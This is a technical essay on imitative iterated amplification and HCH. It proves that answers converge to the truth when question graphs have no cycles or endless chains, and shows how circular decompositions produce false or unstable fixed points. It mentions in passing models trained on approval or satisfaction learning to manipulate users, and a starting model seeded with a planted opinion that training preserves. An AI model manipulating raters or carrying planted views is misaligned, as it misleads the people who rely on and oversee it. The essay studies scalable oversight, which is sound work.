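# Iterated amplification and whether it converges to the truth when questions do not depend on each other in a circle

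## How imitative amplification works

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI model to answer questions too hard for any person to answer alone. A person answers each training question by giving the model easier questions and combining its replies, and the model then trains on the person's answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tested it on small algorithmic problems. In imitative amplification, the model learns only by imitating the assisted person's answers.

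Ideally, the answers would converge to the truth. In a 2020 forum exchange, a researcher said he would expect this to be provable for problems in which no question depends on itself through other questions. So far the discussion is mostly theoretical. An appendix to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the oversight techniques that nobody has yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

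### The missing training signal

Training a model requires some way of marking its answers as better or worse. In Go, the rules determine who won, and in photo labelling, people can judge the labels. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train models on tasks where neither method works, which they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier, or managing the security of a large computer network. A person can't perform these tasks well or judge someone else's performance well.

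The two obvious ways around this are both bad. One is to wait and see how a policy turns out, but then each training example takes years. The other is to train on something measurable that usually goes along with what you want, such as how satisfied users say they are. But a capable model trained hard on satisfaction ratings may learn that manipulating users raises the ratings faster than serving users does.

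Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, state the general problem more formally. Suppose a function f maps each question to its right answer, but people cannot compute f. One problem is how to design a training process that teaches a model f, and another is how to check that a finished model computes f. They complain that research on overseeing AI has worked mostly on checking and has largely ignored teaching. Imitative amplification is a proposal for teaching a model without using the right answers to hard questions, since nobody has them.

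### The training loop

Imitative amplification is built around a procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this procedure Amp(M). The 2018 paper uses different notation for the same thing. Amp(M), the amplified human, takes in a question and gives an answer, just as M does, so M can learn to imitate it.

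Christiano and colleagues fill in the details like this:

1. Draw a question Q from some collection of training questions.
2. H thinks of a subquestion that would help with Q and puts it to M. H reads M's reply, thinks of another subquestion, and goes on like this for a fixed number of turns.
3. H writes down an answer A to the original question.
4. M trains to predict A when given Q.

The loop then repeats with the slightly changed M. H's decomposition of a question is how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. In step 4, M trains only on the pair of Q and A, so it is not trained to produce the subquestions H asked.

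If M learned perfectly in every round, the whole process would come down to one line. Write $M_0$ for the starting model and $M_n$ for the model after n rounds. Then

$$M_{n+1} = \mathrm{Amp}(M_n).$$

In practice, M changes a little at a time while new answers keep coming in. In the 2018 experiments, the model that answered the subquestions was an average over roughly the last thousand batches of training, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable. To reduce human effort, the 2018 paper also trains a second model to predict what H would ask and conclude, and uses it in place of H most of the time. In the experiments, H was itself a hard-coded algorithm. The second model's task is easier than M's because it only has to learn how to take one step, not how to solve the whole problem. But it needs constant retraining, because it has to predict H's reactions to M's replies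 and those replies keep changing.

The training questions have to include the questions people care about and every subquestion H asks while answering them. If H asks M about something that never comes up in step 1, M has had no training on it, so H cannot count on the answer being right.

The method is closely related to the training of AlphaZero, a system that plays chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero used its neural network inside a search over possible moves, then trained the network on the better moves that the search found. Amplification replaces the search with a human who uses several copies of M. AlphaZero had an external objective, because the rules of the game determine who wins, but amplification has none, as Christiano and colleagues stress. What counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H combines the replies.

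### Two transit designs

The 2018 paper gives the example of a city that wants to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better. One could train a model on the opinions of human planners, but those may be far from optimal. Or one could train it on how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

Under amplification, H breaks the question into a first level of subquestions, asking M to compare the usefulness of the two designs, compare their total costs, and look for risks in each. Each of these is also a hard question. Comparing total costs, for example, leads to a second level of subquestions about construction, maintenance over the years, non-financial drawbacks such as disruption during the work, and how to weigh money now against money later.

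When H asks M to compare total costs, M answers directly, as well as its training so far allows, without passing the question down to further copies of itself. The second level of questions comes at another time, when step 1 happens to draw "compare the total costs" as the question for H to work on. H then asks about construction and maintenance, writes an answer, and M trains on it. The next time H has to choose between the designs, M gives a better answer about costs.

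Here is how it might go from the beginning, supposing that H can look up construction and maintenance figures for comparable lines without any help. $M_0$ is random, so it replies to everything with nonsense. H finds the maintenance figures anyway, and M learns them. Asked in the same round which design is better, H gets useless replies about cost and usefulness and can only offer a snap judgment. M learns that too. In the second round, H compares total costs with the help of a model that now gives sensible answers about construction and maintenance. In the third, H weighs the two designs using a sensible comparison of costs. (Usefulness and risks have to come up through their own subquestions in the same way.)

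So good answers spread upward from the easy questions, by about one level per round if the copying is perfect. The question at the top gets an answer in every round, and M learns the bad early answers before it learns better ones. Christiano and colleagues describe M as chasing a moving target, because at each point Amp(M) should be modestly smarter than M alone, and M is always catching up with it.

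This depends on H doing better with several copies of M than one copy does alone, though the improvement can be small. In the paper's example, ten agents who together do "10% better" than a single agent still provide something worth learning from. The factored cognition hypothesis is a much stronger assumption. It holds that people can build answers to hard questions entirely out of small pieces of thinking.

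### What the model keeps

After training, you can ask M which design is better and it answers directly, without needing the subquestions. The 2018 paper calls the decomposition an artifact of training and says that the procedure M learns will generally not mirror it. M might learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

One reason to want this is that it saves computation. Suppose H asks ten subquestions about every question, each of those needs ten more, and the easy questions lie six levels down. Answering one question by working through every level takes a million consultations at the bottom level alone. Each training example takes only ten consultations, because M answers the subquestions directly, using what it learned earlier in training. Another reason is that breaking a problem into pieces and solving each one independently is often clumsy, and a model that had to use H's pieces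 would be limited to that method.

Once the structure is thrown away, readers can't trace M's final answer about the transit designs back through the costs to the maintenance figures, so any reason to trust the answer has to come from how the training went.

### Copying H and pleasing H

So far, M's target has been the answer that H gives. Another family of methods uses Amp(M) to score answers instead. M proposes an answer, H consults M and scores the answer, and M trains to maximise the score. Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification. Christiano and colleagues trained M by imitation in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified human and train M to maximise it.

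In the transit case, imitation and approval can lead M to write different comparisons. With imitation, M learns to write the one H would have written after asking about costs and risks, while with approval it learns to write the one H will like best. If H tends not to notice when a comparison leaves out the disruption from building work, such a comparison may well score higher than an honest one.

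People are often better at recognising a good idea than at having one, so a model trained for approval could come up with arguments that no human would have produced. Training a model to imitate H doesn't push it to do this. But the freedom that approval allows makes it much harder to predict the result of training. The ideal end result of imitation consists only of humans, whereas with approval, as Hubinger points out, humans alternate with models that each optimise for the approval of the human they answer to, so an argument about the humans no longer covers the whole system.

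He notes that if H writes an answer before seeing M's, and the score measures only how close M's answer is to H's, then maximising approval amounts to imitation. Except in that case, the claim about convergence to the truth applies only to imitation, and a proof of it would not carry over to a model trained for approval.

### HCH and fixed points

The ideal end result of imitation is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name older than the 2018 paper. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a LessWrong post by Paul Christiano, who first published the text in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine to consult. So Hugh can consult a perfect copy of Hugh, who can consult another perfect copy, and so on without end.

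*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes the tree as if time stopped for each person when they asked a question and restarted when the answer was ready. Each person would then get answers instantly, however many people it took to produce them.

The commenter cousin_it asked about a limited version with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. paulfchristiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it was also less optimistic, arguing that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

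The link between HCH and training is the idea of a fixed point. A model M is a fixed point if it already gives the same answers as the human who consults it:

$$M = \mathrm{Amp}(M).$$

Training does not change such a model, because step 4 of the loop has nothing left to correct. HCH satisfies the equation by definition, since it answers every question as Hugh would if he could consult HCH. This is why Hubinger says that HCH is the limit of imitative amplification.

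$M_1$ imitates H with useless help, which is roughly H alone. $M_2$ imitates H consulting $M_1$, so it behaves like H consulting people who work alone. $M_3$ adds another layer of people on top. With perfect copying, n rounds give a tree of humans n levels deep with the random starting model underneath. HCH is the same tree with infinitely many levels.

The process reaches HCH only if the copying is perfect. Hubinger says in a footnote that this takes a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which means unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess, which HCH could play perfectly by giving every possible line of play to somebody in the tree. No model trained this way could do that, so it is safer to think of HCH as the target of the process.

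### Three things convergence could mean

The statement that imitative amplification converges to the truth combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

One assumption is that training settles down. M changes in every round, so Amp(M) changes too, and nothing in the loop guarantees that these changes die out. For example, H might answer a yes-or-no question by putting the same question to M and giving the opposite answer. If M says yes in this round, it will learn to say no, and in the next round it will learn to say yes again. This can continue forever, even if M learns to copy Amp(M) perfectly in every round.

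Another is that the answers it settles on are the ones HCH would give. If training stops changing M, then M is a fixed point, but there may be more than one. If H passes every question to M unaltered and repeats the reply, then Amp(M) = M for every M, so every model is a fixed point and training has no effect. It is then unclear what "the answer HCH would give" refers to. When cousin_it asked about multiple fixed points, paulfchristiano agreed that HCH "isn't uniquely defined" unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of queries eventually ends.

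The last is that HCH's answers are true. Suppose H never thinks to ask about disruption during construction. Every copy of H in the tree has the same blind spot, so HCH gets the total cost wrong. Training could then converge exactly to HCH's answer and still give the city a wrong figure. The question of what a tram line costs to maintain has a true answer, but which design is "better" depends partly on value judgments, such as how to compare benefits to different people. For that kind of question, the most one can ask is that M's answer properly reflects H's values. paulfchristiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify a human's "enlightened judgment", which is a weaker claim than saying its answers are true.

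Much of the theory assumes the first claim. For example, Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) assumes a model that is already optimal for the imitation objective and works out which problems it could solve. This helps explain fixed points but doesn't show whether training would reach one. Lechner and colleagues raise the same objection about debate, a related method in which two models argue in front of a human judge. They note that the honest side may have a winning strategy that training never finds.

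### Drawing the questions as a graph

The contrary H and the H who just repeats M's reply both ask M the question they are supposed to be answering. We can describe such dependencies in general with a dependency graph, which has a dot for every question and an arrow from each question to every subquestion that H asks in answering it.

For the transit example, put "Which design is better?" at the top, with arrows down to "usefulness", "total cost" and "risks". From "total cost" draw arrows to "construction cost" and "maintenance cost", and leave out the rest. H can look up both of those, so no arrows lead out of them. A question that H answers correctly without consulting M is a base question. The word "correctly" belongs to the definition, because a question that H answers alone and gets wrong has no arrows leading out of it either. (The 2018 experiments had "primitive questions" in much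 the same role, which received the correct answer immediately without going through the model.)

Suppose "usefulness" has two more questions under it, one about ridership and one about train frequency. To say how many people will ride the new line, H wants to know how often the trains will run. But the operator will run more trains if there are more passengers, so to answer the frequency question, H wants to know the ridership. The arrows between the two questions go both ways and form a cycle, which is a chain of subquestions that leads back to the question it started from. The contrary H is the shortest possible case, with a single arrow from a question to itself. A graph without cycles is acyclic, and people in the forum discussions call it a DAG (directed acyclic graph).

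Two questions can depend on the same subquestion without creating a cycle. Ridership might matter for usefulness and also for maintenance cost, since full trains wear out faster. Arrows from both questions then lead to the same dot, which is harmless as long as no arrows lead back up. Vaniver, commenting on paulfchristiano's post, observed that a tree of humans proving a theorem might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. This repetition wastes work but doesn't make the reasoning circular.

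H chooses each subquestion after reading M's earlier replies, so an early, incoherent M might lead H to ask questions that a well-trained M never would. For the graph to stay the same throughout training, it has to include an arrow for every subquestion that H might ask, whatever M replies. A problem is then acyclic if these arrows form no loops.

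## The convergence claim and its proof for questions without cycles

The claim that imitative amplification converges to the truth comes from the comments under Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), a post that proposes a different way to train a question-answering model. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that Hubinger's scheme would lead a model to the truth and offered a test case. Someone flips N coins, and the question is how many came up heads. The model can see all the coins, but the human H can look at only one at a time.

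Shah asked whether training with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration would produce a model that reports the true number. He guessed that Hubinger's scheme would not, but he was more hopeful about imitative amplification. Because the coin example has no cycles, he wrote, "I'd expect you could prove that imitative iterated amplification converges to the truth".

He made this remark in brackets, about one example, and gave no proof. He also said he might write code to try Hubinger's scheme on the coins. Dozens of later posts and comments link to Hubinger's post, but none has a title indicating that it contains the code or a proof for the coin case.

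The proof is short, and Shah described the idea behind it earlier in the thread. If H always breaks a claim into "smaller" claims, every line of argument ends in a claim H can check without help, and training can build up from those claims to larger ones.

### Eight coins

Suppose there are eight coins, and they land heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, heads. The right answer is 5.

When H is asked about a single coin, it looks at the coin and answers 1 for heads or 0 for tails. When H is asked about a longer list, it splits the list in half, asks M how many heads are in each half, and adds the two replies. (Hubinger suggested the same trick for adding up a list of numbers in the thread.) Starting from the full list produces 15 questions: one about all eight coins, two about groups of four, four about pairs and eight about single coins. The dependency graph has an arrow from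 each list to its two halves. It can't contain a cycle, because a half is always shorter than the list it came from.

The starting model $M_0$ answers 9 to all 15 questions and is wrong each time. In each round, H answers all 15 with the current model's help, and the next model copies H's answers exactly.

| Questions | True answers | $M_0$ | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
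|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 single coins | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 9 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 pairs | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 18 | right | right | right |
| 2 fours | 3, 2 | 9 | 18 | 36 | right | right |
| All eight | 5 | 9 | 18 | 36 | 72 | right |
| Number right, out of 15 | | 0 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

In the first round, H looks at the single coins and gets them all right. When asked about a pair, H asks M about each coin, gets 9 twice and answers 18. H answers 18 for the fours and the full list in the same way. In the second round, M answers correctly for single coins, so H gets the pairs right. But M now gives 18 for each pair, so H answers 36 for each four. The correct answers move up one level per round and reach the full list in round four. A fifth round would change nothing, because H would get the same correct replies and do the same sums.

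The answer to the top question goes 9, 18, 36, 72, 5, getting worse each round until the last, when it becomes exactly right. Someone watching only that answer would conclude after three rounds that training was failing. Answers can therefore converge in this sense without getting gradually closer to the truth. The answer to each question depends on the starting model until the questions below it are answered correctly, and after that the starting model has no influence on it.

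The number of rounds depends on how H splits the list. Another commenter in the thread described finding a sum by taking the last number and asking M for the sum of all the others. If H did this with the coins, there would be 8 questions instead of 15, but they would form a single chain, so training would take 8 rounds instead of 4. With a million coins, halving needs about two million questions and 21 rounds, while removing one coin at a time needs a million questions and a million rounds.

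### The three premises

The general proof takes as premises three facts that make the coin example work. For simplicity, suppose that each question has one correct answer and that H asks a limited number of subquestions about each question. Suppose also that H is consistent, meaning that H always does the same thing next when given the same question and the same replies. H's work on a question is an error-free run if every reply H receives is correct.

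1. **Finite rank.** The rank of a question is the length of the longest chain of subquestions below it. If H asks nothing, the rank is 0. Otherwise it is one more than the highest rank among the subquestions. For this purpose, only subquestions that H asks in error-free runs count. The premise is that every question has a finite rank.
2. **Local correctness.** If every reply that H receives is correct, then H's answer is correct too. When H asks nothing there are no replies to be wrong, so H has to answer those questions correctly alone. That makes them base questions.
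3. **Exact copying.** After each round, M gives exactly the answer that the amplified human gave, on every question, subquestions included.

In the coin example, single coins have rank 0, pairs have rank 1, groups of four have rank 2 and the full list has rank 3. Local correctness holds because H can read a coin and add two numbers. Exact copying was part of the set-up, and Shah's condition of unlimited data and capacity was meant to provide it.

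The premises require only that H take one step correctly, given correct help. H doesn't have to be able to recognise a right answer to a hard question. For example, H never checks the count for the full list against the coins.

### The induction

We want to prove that after k+1 rounds, and after every later round, M correctly answers every question of rank k or less, regardless of the starting model's answers. We use induction on k, first proving the statement for rank 0 and then showing that if it holds up to any rank k, it also holds for rank k+1. We write $t(q)$ for the correct answer to q.

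If $q$ has rank 0, H asks no subquestions, so H's answer doesn't depend on M. H answers correctly by local correctness, and $M_1(q) = t(q)$ by exact copying. The same argument applies in every later round.

For the inductive step, suppose that the statement holds up to rank k, and let q have rank k+1. In round k+2, H works on q with the help of $M_{k+1}$, which by assumption is right about every question of rank k or less.

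H chooses the first subquestion before hearing anything from M, so it is the same subquestion that H would ask in an error-free run. Its rank is therefore at most k, and $M_{k+1}$ answers it correctly. H now has exactly the information that H would have at this point in an error-free run, and so H asks the same second subquestion. That one also has rank k or less, so H again gets a correct reply, and this continues until H has no more subquestions. The whole run was error-free. By local correctness H's answer is correct, and by exact copying

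$$M_{k+2}(q) = \mathrm{Amp}(M_{k+1})(q) = t(q).$$

In later rounds H consults later models, which are also right about every question of rank k or less, so H's answer to q stays correct. This completes the proof.

If the highest rank among the questions is R, then M answers all of them correctly after R+1 rounds. If the questions cover lists of coins of every length, there is no highest rank, so there may be no round after which M answers all of them correctly. Still, for each question there is a round after which M always answers it correctly.

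The proof also shows that every fixed point answers all questions of finite rank correctly. Suppose M is a fixed point, so that M = Amp(M), and use it as the starting model. Training never changes it, so the model after k+1 rounds is still M. We have shown that the model after k+1 rounds is right about every question of rank k or less, so M is right about them. Any two fixed points therefore agree on all questions of finite rank. HCH is a fixed point, so it also answers these questions correctly, and "the answer HCH would give" has a definite meaning for each of them.

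Amplification gets a question right if the premises hold for that question and for everything below it in the graph, even if they fail elsewhere. In the transit example, ridership and train frequency depended on each other in a circle, so the proof doesn't cover the usefulness of a design. It still covers total cost, as long as H can look up construction and maintenance costs and add them correctly.

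### A human who guesses

In Shah's original example, H used a different rule from the one above, answering with the number of known heads plus half the number of unseen coins. This is a reasonable estimate if whoever reveals coins to H picks them at random. In Hubinger's scheme, a second model is meant to show H things that might change the answer. In imitative amplification nobody does this, so H learns only what H looks at or asks about.

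Suppose, then, that H uses this guessing rule under amplification, on the same eight coins. H looks at the first coin, sees heads and adds half of the remaining seven:

$$1 + \tfrac{7}{2} = 4.5.$$

The true answer is 5. H asked no subquestions, so the graph has no arrows and therefore no cycle. M learns to output 4.5 in the first round and never changes. This is also HCH's answer and the only fixed point. The process has converged to a wrong answer, and it would do so however the coins landed, because with seven unseen coins the estimate always ends in a half.

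What fails is premise 2. H received no false replies, because H received no replies, and still gave a wrong answer.

Even a human who consults M can fail in the same way as this H, which never asks M a question and so arguably isn't using amplification. Suppose H asks M about the first half of the list and guesses that half the coins in the second half are heads. The question about all eight coins then leads to one about the first four, then the first two, then the first coin. The full list has rank 3 again, and with correct copying the answers settle at 1 for the first coin, 1.5 for the pair, 2.5 for the four and 4.5 for the full list. This takes four rounds, the same number as the correct method.

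If no chain of subquestions goes on forever, counting every subquestion that H might ask whatever M replied, then exact copying is enough to make training settle on the same answers from any starting model. The proof is the one above, with "correct" replaced by "settled". Local correctness is assumed only to ensure that the settled answers are true.

Shah's remark, read literally, therefore holds only for a different H from the one he had just described. With the guessing rule there are no cycles, yet amplification doesn't converge to the truth. Shah presumably had in mind an H who adds up the parts properly, and he knew this was a lot to ask. He said of Hubinger's scheme that H could solve the coin problem with the right strategy, but that it isn't reasonable to assume H could discover such strategies for every question people might want to ask.

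If H has a fixed number of turns, H can avoid guessing by asking M about every coin only when the list is short. With eight coins, H looks at one, asks about the other seven and adds up the answers. The number of subquestions grows with the list, so a long enough list forces H back to guessing. Splitting the list in half takes two subquestions however long the list is. Local correctness can therefore depend on how well H splits the question, even when every part of the work is easy. Whether human steps are reliable enough on harder questions is a separate problem.

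### Wrong turns early in training

Premise 1 counts only the subquestions that H asks when all the replies are correct. When an early model replies with nonsense, H may ask subquestions that lead back to the original question, so the premise looks too weak at first.

Suppose H wants the total cost of a tram line and first asks M what maintenance will cost. If the answer is plausible, H asks about construction and adds the two figures. If the answer is absurd, H asks M for the total cost instead and repeats M's answer. The graph of everything H might ask so has an arrow from "total cost" to itself, which is a cycle.

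In the first round, $M_0$ gives the maintenance cost as minus forty million. H gives up, asks $M_0$ for the total cost instead, gets "Tuesday" and records that as the answer, which M then learns. In the same round, H also answers the maintenance and construction questions by looking up the figures, and M learns those answers too. In the second round, H asks about maintenance and gets a sensible figure, so H no longer has a reason to ask M for the total. H asks about construction, adds the two figures and gets the total right.

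The arrow from "total cost" to itself is still there. If M gave another absurd figure for maintenance, H would follow it again, but the proof shows that with exact copying M never will. H always chooses the first subquestion before hearing anything from M, so M can't mislead H until it has answered at least one question. Once M answers that question correctly, H can only go wrong at the second reply or later, and once M also answers the second correctly, at the third or later.

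This version of the premise allows more decompositions than a ban on all possible cycles, but it is harder to check in advance, because the subquestions H asks in error-free runs depend on the correct replies, which nobody knows for hard questions. Ruling out every possible cycle for halving, by contrast, only requires knowing that half a list is shorter than the whole.

### The order of updates

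The induction assumes that H answers all the questions in a round together and that M then learns all the new answers at once. Real training goes through questions in batches, and M changes between batches, but this does not affect the conclusion.

Suppose that training picks one question at a time. H answers it with the help of the current M, and M then changes its answer to that question only. Training can pick questions in any order, as long as it keeps returning to every question. M's answer to a rank 0 question becomes right the first time the question is picked and stays right afterwards. A rank 1 question has finitely many subquestions in its error-free run, all of rank 0. Training eventually picks all of them, and the next time it picks the rank 1 question, H answers it correctly. The same reasoning works for rank 2 and every rank above it.

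The order of updates affects only how fast M converges. With the eight coins, M gets every answer right after 15 updates if training starts with the single coins and works up to the full list. If training instead goes repeatedly from the full list down to the single coins, M first gets the full list right on update 46, at the start of the fourth pass. If training picks among the 15 questions uniformly at random, getting every answer right takes at most about 110 updates on average.

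The result also holds if H consults a slightly outdated copy of M, as long as H eventually gets a newer one. Correctness then takes longer to spread from subquestions to the questions that depend on them.

A subquestion that never comes up in training does cause trouble. Suppose training leaves out the question about the third coin, so M never changes its initial answer of 9. H then gets 10 heads for the third and fourth coins, 11 for the first four and 13 for all eight. M's answers still settle after the usual four rounds, and 11 of the 15 are right, but the total for all eight coins, the answer we wanted, is wrong.

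This is familiar from dynamic programming, a standard computer science technique that solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller problems in a table and looking them up when needed. Christiano and colleagues point out that AlphaZero and related methods resemble dynamic programming with a neural network in place of the table. Premise 3 in effect treats the network as a table, where changing one entry never affects another. A real network stores all its answers in the same parameters, so learning one answer can make another less accurate, and this is the most likely way for the premise to fail.

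### Long chains

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (July 2020) contains the closest thing to a published version of the proof. Hubinger's proof has the same structure, but it covers only the fixed point and leaves out the rounds of training.

He has H use M to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following fixed rules. H wants to know whether the machine will accept or reject its input. H takes a complete description of the machine and its tape and works out what they will look like one step later. If the machine has then finished, H reports the result. Otherwise, H gives the new description to M and repeats M's reply.

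Hubinger's induction is on the number of steps left before the machine stops, which serves as the rank. When one step is left, H sees the result directly. When more are left, H passes M a question that is one step closer to the end, and H is right if M answers it correctly. Local correctness holds because H only has to apply one rule of the machine and pass on a reply.

This method only works for machines with reasonably short tapes, because H has to read and write out the whole tape each time. Six days later, Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) avoided this limit by having H ask about one small piece of the computation at a time, either the machine's state after step i or the symbol at a given place on the tape after step i. H can answer any such question from the answers to a few questions about step i−1, and so on back to step 0, where H knows the starting state and tape. Many questions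 about step i share the same subquestions, but each question depends only on questions about earlier steps, so there can't be a cycle.

With this method the machine can run for a very long time, because H can write even a huge step number in a few digits. For example, $2^{100}$ has only 31 digits. No question gets too long for H, and every question has a finite rank, so the induction applies.

But the rank of the final question is then about $2^{100}$, and under exact copying the correct answer can take about that many rounds to arrive. At a billion rounds per second, that would take about forty trillion years. This doesn't affect Hubinger's result, because he assumes a model that has already reached the fixed point, but it matters a great deal for the claim about training. A finite rank guarantees that the right answer will arrive eventually, but the rank must be small for it to arrive in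 a useful amount of time. Eight coins take four rounds because halving keeps the rank low.

Commenters under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about the value of such proofs. One argued that no physical machine could carry out the ideal policy for problems this hard, so proofs about that policy don't establish the safety of any model anyone could build. Another accepted that real models won't be optimal but still wanted to know what would happen at the optimum, and trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it converges given infinite data and computing power. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, and they also apply to the induction here.

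### Chains that never end

Hubinger's proof considers only problems on which the machine always finishes. Without that restriction, the proof would fail because some machines never stop, even though no question depends on itself.

Suppose a machine starts at 0 and counts upwards forever. Let $q_j$ be the question "When the machine has reached j, will it go on to accept?" To answer $q_j$, H works out one step, sees that the machine has reached j+1 and hasn't finished, and repeats M's answer to $q_{j+1}$. The correct answer is always no, because the machine never stops and so never accepts. Local correctness holds because H is right about $q_j$ whenever M is right about $q_{j+1}$. M can copy H as exactly as you like. The questions form no cycle, because each $q_j$ depends only on $q_{j+1}$.

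But H never gets to a question that H can answer without M. After n rounds, the model's answer is

$$M_n(q_j) = M_0(q_{j+n}).$$

Training only moves the starting model's answers down the chain, one place per round. If $M_0$ answers yes to everything, M always answers yes and is always wrong. If $M_0$ answers no to everything, M is always right, but only by luck. Both models are fixed points. If $M_0$ answers yes for even numbers and no for odd ones, M changes its answer to every question in every round, so it never converges.

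Premise 1 therefore has to exclude endless chains as well as cycles. If H asks a limited number of subquestions each time, requiring that no chain goes on forever is enough, because the longest chain below each question then has a finite length. This condition also excludes cycles, because following a cycle gives an endless chain.

When there are only finitely many questions, as with the coins, an endless chain must eventually repeat a question, so excluding cycles also rules out endless chains. Shah's condition was therefore the right one for his example. But there is no limit to the number of questions in ordinary language, since a person can always ask a longer one. H might respond to each question by asking for more background, without ever repeating a question or reaching one that H can answer alone.

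## What circular decompositions do to the process

A cycle can have much the same effect as an endless chain, except that the starting model's answers keep passing around the same loop of questions. H can create a cycle without noticing, because each step may look like a helpful rewording.

### Two sums that ask each other

Suppose H can't work out 100 + 100 alone, as if the calculation were too long. When H is asked "What is 100 + 100?", H notices that this equals 2 × 100, asks M for that and repeats the reply. When H is asked "What is 2 × 100?", H notices that this equals 100 + 100 and asks M for that. This pair of questions comes from a comment in the 2020 thread.

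Both of H's steps are valid, in that H's answer is correct whenever M's reply is, so local correctness holds. M can also copy H with arbitrary accuracy. Only the premise of finite rank fails, because neither question leads to one that H can answer alone.

Any model that gives both questions the same answer is a fixed point. M can answer 200 to both, or 150, or minus seven.

Now suppose that $M_0$ answers 150 to the addition and 200 to the multiplication. If M learns both new answers at once, the addition gets 200 and the multiplication gets 150. The two answers then swap again in every later round.

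If M learns one answer at a time, the swapping stops. If the addition comes first, H asks for 2 × 100 and hears 200, so M learns 200 for the addition. Both answers are now 200 and never change again. If the multiplication comes first, both end up at 150. The order of updates therefore determines the answer, whereas with the eight coins it affected only the speed of training.

The same thing happens in a longer ring. Suppose H answers each of ten questions by asking M the next one in the ring, and M starts with the right answer to three of them. If M learns all ten new answers at once, the starting answers move around the ring and return to their places after ten rounds. If training picks questions at random, one of the starting answers eventually fills the whole ring, and the probability that it is the right one is 3/10, the right answer's share at the start. If none of the ten starts out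 right, the right answer can never appear, because H only repeats M's answers.

Real training moves M a little at a time. Suppose each answer moves a fraction s of the way towards H's answer in each round. The two answers still add up to 350, because one gains what the other loses, and the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − 2s. With s = 0.1, the gap goes from 50 to 40 to 32, and both answers approach 175. Small steps therefore stop the swapping, but the answers converge to a wrong number that $M_0$ gave to neither question.

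### False answers that support each other

In Shah's example from the thread, M gives two false answers, 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2, and each is the reason for believing the other. He asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where H can check the algebra but not the result. He raised this as a problem for Hubinger's scheme, then added that it could affect iterated amplification too.

For example, when H gets "What is 8 − 5?", H guesses 2 and checks the guess by asking M for 2 + 5. If M replies 8, H answers 2. Otherwise, H counts on its fingers and answers 3. When H gets "What is 2 + 5?", H guesses 8 and checks the guess by asking M for 8 − 5. If M replies 2, H answers 8. Otherwise, H counts and answers 7. Local correctness holds again, since H always counts when M's reply is correct.

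What happens next depends on the starting model:

- If $M_0$ answers 9 to both questions, both checks fail. H counts, M learns 3 and 7, and M is right from then on.
- If $M_0$ answers 2 to the subtraction and 8 to the addition, both checks succeed, and M is wrong for ever.
- If $M_0$ answers 9 to the subtraction and 8 to the addition, one check succeeds and the other fails. With simultaneous updates, M then alternates between the pair 2 and 7 and the pair 3 and 8, so each question gets a right answer every other round.

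Testing M's answers for consistency would not catch the false pair, because 2 and 8 fit together just as well as 3 and 7.

Hubinger agreed that amplification has this problem. He wrote that HCH can have several fixed points unless H breaks questions into subquestions that really are smaller, and that whatever selects among them could have "quite a lot of power over the final result". In these examples, the starting model and the order of updates select the fixed point. In a neural network, the selection would also depend on how the network generalises from one question to another, which nobody chooses on purpose. If the answer about a tram line's usefulness depended on a circle like this, the planners might receive an opinion that came from the random starting model. Somebody who controlled the starting model could also put an opinion there, and training would preserve it.

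### Questions with no stable answer

With the contrary H, who asks M the original question and reverses the reply, the process has no fixed point, because M's answer would have to be the opposite of itself. Updating one question at a time doesn't help, since there is only one question. HCH has no answer either, because each person in the tree reverses the answer of the person below and the tree has no bottom.

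The contrary H also violates local correctness, since H answers wrongly whenever M's reply is right. This is no accident. Suppose that every question has a correct answer and that local correctness holds. If M answers everything correctly, then every reply H receives is correct, so every answer H gives is correct too. In the notation of the proof,

$$\mathrm{Amp}(t) = t.$$

The truth is therefore a fixed point whether or not the graph has cycles. But a cycle can add false fixed points, and it can prevent training from reaching the true one.

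This argument works only if a correct answer exists, and some questions about M don't have one. One example is "Will the model answer no to this question?" H sensibly asks M. If M says yes, H answers no, because M did not say no. If M says no, H answers yes. M's answer then flips every round, although H has made no mistake. A published forecast could behave the same way, for example if passengers avoid a train whenever the model predicts it will be crowded.

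The process does have a fixed point here if the model answers at random. If M answers yes with probability p, then H answers yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal at p = 1/2. Training in small steps will bring M to this point, where its answer is no more informative than a coin toss.

### What a depth budget does

An obvious remedy is to limit how deep the questions may go. Each person in the tree gets a budget, passes on a smaller one, and must answer alone when the budget runs out. A comment in the thread follows a chain of three humans with a budget of 3:

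1. The first human gets "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 3, and asks the second for 2 × 100.
2. The second human has a budget of 2, and asks the third for 100 + 100.
3. The third human has a budget of 1, can't ask anybody, and says 150.

The second human repeats 150 and so does the first. The recursion has ended, but the answer is the third human's guess.

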